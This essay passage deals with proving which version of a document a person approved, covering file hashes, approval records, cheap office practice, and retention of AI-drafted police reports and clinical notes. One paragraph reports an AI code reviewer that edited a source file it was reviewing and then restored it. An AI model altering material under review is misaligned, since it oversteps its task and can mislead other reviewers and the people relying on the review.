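Before sending a PDF to the councillors on Friday morning, the clerk computes its hash and looks for an approval record with the same hash. She also confirms that the record is for Friday's meeting and that the approval hasn't expired or been withdrawn. If the record is signed, she verifies the signature too.

A program can run these checks and block the file if any of them fails. One design for this is the Human Authorization & Review Protocol (HARP), another proposal for recording human approval of what AI agents do. It has separate error codes for a hash that doesn't match, an invalid signature, an expired approval and the reuse of an old one. Separate codes help because each problem needs a different response. An expired approval may take the head of libraries five minutes to renew, but a hash that doesn't match means someone has to find out what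 changed.

HARP also treats "approved" and "executed" as separate states. An office can do the same by recording when it sent the file, who received it and the file's hash. If a councillor later has a different version, the clerk can tell whether the office sent it.

A release check would have helped Mike Lindell's lawyers, who said they had filed the wrong draft. If they had recorded a hash of the brief when they finished checking it, they could have compared it in seconds with the hash of the file they were about to submit. The recorded hash would also have been evidence, made at the time, of which file they had checked, but it would not have shown whether the cases cited in the brief existed.

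The clerk should check the file against the approved hash just before uploading it, because the published copy won't match if the council's website compresses PDFs or stamps a date on every page. She should then look through the published copy and record its hash as well.

A check may fail only because a hidden date in the file differs. The clerk doesn't have to investigate, because she can discard that file and send the stored PDF. Taking the file straight from the "Approved" folder every time prevents most mix-ups.

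### Where a matching hash can mislead

A hash covers only what is inside the file, so it stays the same when a linked spreadsheet or an online chart changes. If the analyst can't copy the figures into the report before approval, she can save the spreadsheet and record its hash as well. Similarly, in CHAP, an AI tool's draft can cite a lookup with hashes of the request and the result. The council could then show which visitor numbers the tool received on Thursday.

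Re-saving a file can change its hash even when the text stays the same. CHAP avoids this for its own messages by converting each one to a standard form before computing the hash, so extra spaces or a different order of fields don't change the hash. Word-processor files are much harder to standardise.

The approver may also see something different from what the file contains. This happened during the review of OpenAI's proofs, in an audit by Sienicki and Sienicki themselves. One step of a proof depended on the probability that a condition fails, which mathematicians can write by putting a bar over its symbol:

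P(W̄ᵢ | W_D)

A program that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar from a formula, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The audit reported an apparent error that made sense for the altered formula, but the objection no longer applied once someone looked at the typeset page. The PDF had not changed, so its hash would have matched throughout.

A PDF can similarly lose a minus sign, a footnote or a table column when someone pastes it into an AI tool or reads it in an email preview. The head of libraries should therefore open the stored PDF, and if she read an extract or a summary, the record should show that. With AI agents, the approver may also need to see what will happen after she agrees. PyPI's *chap ag2* page describes a CHAP add-on that shows the reviewer a message's full text and every action it would trigger.

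Files can also change during a review and change back before it ends. The Daily AI Pulse's *An AI code reviewer can change the evidence* (2026) relays an account from a contributor to Qwen Code, an AI programming tool. In three of four test runs, an AI reviewer edited a source file as an experiment and then restored it. Other AI reviewers were using the same folder and could have read the altered file, though the contributor didn't establish that any did. Because the file was restored, hashes from before and after the review would have matched. This is one person's account of four runs, but the remedy is simple. Each reviewer, human or AI, should read from the frozen version and not from a folder where others are working.

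Nobody can tell from an approval record whether the approver read the file. Shahid and colleagues say that CHAP doesn't defend against a person who approves without reading. A specific scope entry gives some evidence. If the head of libraries writes that she compared the visitor table with the branch returns, a colleague can repeat the comparison and see whether she should have found a mistake.

### A cheap version for a small office

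An office with three staff can do without private keys, timestamping services and chained logs, because email and a read-only folder provide most of the benefit.

The clerk saves the report as a PDF in the "Approved" folder and computes its hash with a command that comes with Windows or macOS. She emails the PDF to the head of libraries with the hash in the message, and copies in someone outside the team, such as the council's solicitor. The head of libraries opens the attachment and replies to everyone: "Approved for council on 9 October. Checked visitor table against branch returns. Did not reread pages 5 to 12." The clerk saves the reply next to the PDF and sends out that same PDF on Friday.

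The reply contains the name, time, purpose, scope and decision, and the quoted message below it contains the hash. The solicitor's copy works as a rough timestamp because it shows when the message arrived and sits in a mailbox that the libraries team can't edit. If the report changes, the clerk starts a new email with the new and old hashes and a line on what changed and why.

To compare two hashes by eye, the clerk can look at the first eight characters. Each character has 16 possible values, so the chance that two different files match by accident is about 1 in 4.3 billion (16⁸), which is low enough to guard against mix-ups. Someone with the right skills could deliberately create two files whose hashes start with the same eight characters, so in a dispute a program should compare all 64.

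If this takes five minutes per report, an office that approves 20 reports a month spends an hour and forty minutes on it. The folder is the weakest point because its administrator can usually replace a file. The solicitor's copy protects against that too, because it includes the PDF.

Digital signatures and outside timestamps become worthwhile when the people who keep the records could gain by changing them, as Maughan could. They are also worthwhile when a court or regulator may need to rely on an approval years later, after the people involved have left and the old mailboxes are gone.

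## Should every AI draft be kept?

An approval record identifies the version that someone accepted. Finding out what the AI tool first wrote, or what the person changed before accepting it, requires the earlier text. In the Lindell case, Judge Nina Wang could check the lawyers' account largely because their drafts and emails had survived.

The dispute over keeping AI drafts centres on American police departments. Several companies sell tools that draft a report from an officer's body-camera audio, and the officer then edits and signs it. Prosecutors often rely on these reports when deciding whether to charge someone, so a false statement in one can do serious harm.

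### Why Draft One kept no drafts

The best-known tool is Draft One, made by Axon, which also makes the cameras. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One did not save its first draft or any later versions. An officer could edit the text in a browser and paste it into the department's own records system, and the draft was lost when the window closed. The logs recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed a statement about reviewing it, but not which sentences came from the tool.

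Some police departments couldn't list the reports that AI had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) that their AI-assisted reports were not searchable. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, which puts a disclosure at the bottom of each one, searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. A one-line disclosure is therefore useful for finding AI-assisted reports even where nobody keeps the drafts.

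Axon chose this design. One of its product managers said in a recorded discussion that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and attorneys' offices. A spokesperson gave a different reason in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. Departments have long saved and disclosed only the final report, the spokesperson said, and Draft One follows the same practice. Another Axon official pointed out that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft.

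EFF replied that a Draft One report has two authors, unlike a draft an officer types alone. This is a good answer for the first draft. An officer's changes to their own wording may reveal little, but when software writes the first draft, the officer is the first person to check it, and nobody can judge that check without seeing the software's original text.

Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a programme in which a language model compares AI drafts with the submitted police reports and summarises the edits so that Axon can improve the product. Police departments can leave the programme.

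Without the draft, a supervisor has only crude evidence of an officer's contribution. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), a department can block a report until the officer has changed 10% to 40% of the words. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* says that officers in Warren, Michigan, have to write only 10% of each narrative. Axon counts moved words as changed, so an officer could meet the requirement by swapping two paragraphs. The percentage would not show whether he had done that or corrected a false accusation.

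### What California requires

California's SB 524 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, a police department that uses AI for any part of an official report must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. The law defines the first draft as the one "produced solely by artificial intelligence".

The department must also keep an audit trail for the same period. It must identify at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used to create the report. The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true and correct.

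The law doesn't require a record of intermediate edits. An early version of the bill, available on LegiPlex, would have required departments to keep all drafts and a record of every change. A later version would have required the audit trail to name anyone who changed a report. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 524* (2025) says that the Assembly narrowed the audit trail. LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a law firm's update, repeats some of the earlier wording and says that departments must keep all drafts and record who made edits. A department that followed this advice would keep far more than the enacted law requires.

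The first and last versions of a draft show what changed, but not who changed it. If Butler Snow had kept only those two versions of the second Alabama motion, they would have shown a new citation, but not that Matthew Reeves, rather than William Cranford, had added it.

Utah requires police to disclose AI use and the report's author to certify that they checked it for accuracy, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse AI-assisted narratives, and Connecticut's prosecutors imposed a moratorium on them in 2026. Refusing these narratives avoids the question of whether to keep drafts, as long as officers admit to using AI.

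### What the first draft leaves out

The public defenders who sponsored SB 524 told legislators that Draft One already had everything the bill required, but the product did not keep first drafts. EFF argued that police could not lawfully use it if the bill passed. Axon then announced a feature for December 2025 that saves the original draft as it stood before the officer inserted it into the report and began editing. The feature is available only in the United States and is off by default so that departments can update their retention rules before turning it on.

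The officer may already have contributed to that text, because Draft One lets officers type or dictate extra details before it writes the narrative, and then works them in. Axon doesn't store those details, although the log shows whether the officer supplied any. If the first draft says that a suspect made a threatening gesture, and nobody on the recording mentions one, either the officer added it or the tool invented it, and the saved draft doesn't show which.

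An Arizona court faced a similar gap in November 2026, in a drunk-driving case reported in ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*. The state trooper had used a tool called Truleo for his report. A note at the end said that all the facts came from the officer's own account, but the court papers did not include that account. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel wrote that he couldn't tell how much of the narrative AI had written, so he was "unable to determine probable cause at this time." He released the suspect, whom prosecutors later charged.

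Fenzel lacked the material that went into the tool. California's rule on first drafts wouldn't necessarily have supplied it, because a first draft is the tool's output. When a tool rewrites a person's notes, the notes are at least as important to keep as the draft.

A lawyer for the trooper's department told Pereira and Watts, in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*, that department policy requires troopers to check drafts against camera footage and other evidence, and requires supervisors to review the reports. The trooper may have done all of that, but Fenzel could not tell from the report.

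Later that month, Fenzel gave limited weight to a Draft One report from the town of Gilbert, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. He found probable cause for the lesser charges but rejected the most serious one because the facts did not show a threat of imminent injury, not because of the AI. Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in that court who had raised the issue, so the two orders are evidence of one judicial officer's view, not of a trend.

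The county's prosecutors had already drafted a fuller disclosure for officers to use, stating that AI helped only with matters such as grammar and organisation and that the officer provided all the facts. An officer whose first draft came from Draft One could hardly sign that truthfully. Even a true disclosure rests on the officer's word unless the draft is kept so that someone else can check it.

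Little public evidence yet shows how California's courts or defence lawyers use the saved drafts. EFF notes that California fully exempts police narrative reports from public disclosure, so outsiders will struggle to learn much about them.

### Disclosure, cost and confusion

The "disclosure headaches" Axon cites are a real burden. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, told a conference that drafts, prompts and logs could all become relevant in criminal cases, lawsuits and public records requests, Police1 reports. At five minutes per report, comparing each of Palm Beach County's 3,000 reports with its first draft would take a prosecutor 250 hours. AI assistance may not save any time to offset those hours. In a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports, it did not significantly reduce writing time.

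But Atstupenas also said that a difference between the draft and the final report could matter a great deal if it favoured the defendant. The burden of disclosure is therefore a poor reason to delete a draft, because the defendant may most need the one that the prosecutor is most reluctant to hand over.

A saved draft can also be unfair to the officer. If Draft One mishears a witness and the officer corrects it, a defence lawyer could present the correction as a change of story. The Peace Officers Research Association of California had a related worry about SB 524. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), it feared that lawyers would use the AI disclosure to cast doubt on officers' accounts, whatever edits the officers had made. The law partly addresses the problem by providing that only the official report can be the officer's statement. Axon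 also marks downloaded drafts as AI-generated, so there should be little confusion over which text is official. A saved draft can also help the officer by showing that they caught a mistake.

The association also objected to the cost. The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated it might exceed $150,000 across roughly 600 agencies, or about $250 each. The estimate covers new policies and changes to the tools, but not the time lawyers later spend reading the drafts. Storing the text costs almost nothing. Draft One's longest setting produces up to 800 words, about 5 kilobytes of plain text, so a million drafts would take around 5 gigabytes. Audio and video recordings take far more space, but police already keep many of those recordings as evidence.

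Privacy is a better objection, because someone could leak or misuse any extra copy of a report about a crime victim. The supplier may also see the copy, because SB 524 lets suppliers access police data for "accuracy improvement, or system refinement", though it bars them from selling or sharing the data.

### Clinical notes

AI tools also draft notes from recordings of medical appointments, and a clinic may delete the recording and the draft once the clinician has signed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a doctor told legislators that one tool recorded an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in their yard.

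If a clinician signed a note like that and the clinic deleted everything else, the patient would have only their own word to dispute the signed medical record. But if the clinician caught the mistake, keeping the draft would preserve a false and damaging claim about the patient, perhaps for years.

European data protection law makes it hard to keep such drafts just in case. The General Data Protection Regulation limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and lets an organisation keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. A clinic could still keep drafts to measure how often the tool makes mistakes, but a sample would usually be enough.

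Police can often check a disputed report against camera footage. If a clinic has deleted its recording of a conversation, the AI draft may be the closest remaining record, but it is a poor substitute because it may contain the disputed mistake. A clinic that wants to protect patients should therefore keep the recording and the draft for a short time, show the patient the signed note, and delete the recording and draft if nobody objects.

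### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires logs, which are not the same as drafts. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including those that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. A log entry could record that the system ran at 9:10 and returned an error, but contain none of the text the system wrote.

The Act is more specific about logs for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. These logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. This is closer to a record of what the reviewer saw.

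Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act require a system's provider and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs under their control. Each must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. These duties start with the Act's other postponed high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest. Six months would be too short for many criminal cases. California avoids this problem by tying its retention period to how long the report itself is kept.

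### Keeping less than everything

An office doesn't have to choose between keeping every draft and keeping none.

| What the office keeps | What it can show | What it can't prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First AI draft and approved version | Which words changed | Who changed them, or what the person told the tool |
| Approved version and a summary of the edits | Roughly what kind of changes someone made | The exact words, or that the summary is right |
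| Approved version and a hash of the deleted draft | Whether a copy that turns up later is genuine | What the draft said, if no copy survives |
| All drafts for a fixed period | The full history, until the period ends | What the drafts said after that |
| Approved version only | What the person accepted | What the AI wrote |

Keeping summaries of edits instead of the drafts themselves saves little and loses a lot of detail. An example in Axon's document reads "Addition of evidence and chain of custody to document weapon." That would help a product team count common edits, but a court would want to know which weapon was added and whether the officer or the tool mentioned it first.

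Keeping a hash of a deleted draft is useful mainly when someone else may have a copy of the draft, such as a supplier or the other side in a lawsuit. A hash also doesn't always keep the draft's contents private. If the draft was a form with 200 possible diagnoses and no other unknown details, anyone with the hash could hash all 200 versions and see which one matched. Adding a long random code to the text before hashing it prevents this, provided the office keeps the code secret.

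A fixed period works if it is longer than people usually take to complain, if staff can stop the deletion once a dispute begins, and if the software supports it. Axon's software can delete retained drafts automatically along with the footage, but not on a separate schedule. In its guide, Axon therefore tells departments that keep reports longer than footage to keep all drafts indefinitely, which may be longer than they keep the reports. If a department blacks out part of a narrative when it seals a case, its records system deletes the whole original draft. A California department that still holds the report should save a copy of the draft first.

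For police reports, the harm a wrong sentence can cause justifies keeping the officer's input, the first AI draft and the signed version for as long as the report exists. The libraries report needs less, so the council could keep the approved PDF permanently and the drafts only until the time for challenging the decision has passed. The version history in ordinary office software can often keep drafts that long. The council should write the rule down before anyone complains, because a clerk who deletes drafts the day after a complaint will look as if she is hiding something, even if the deletion was routine.
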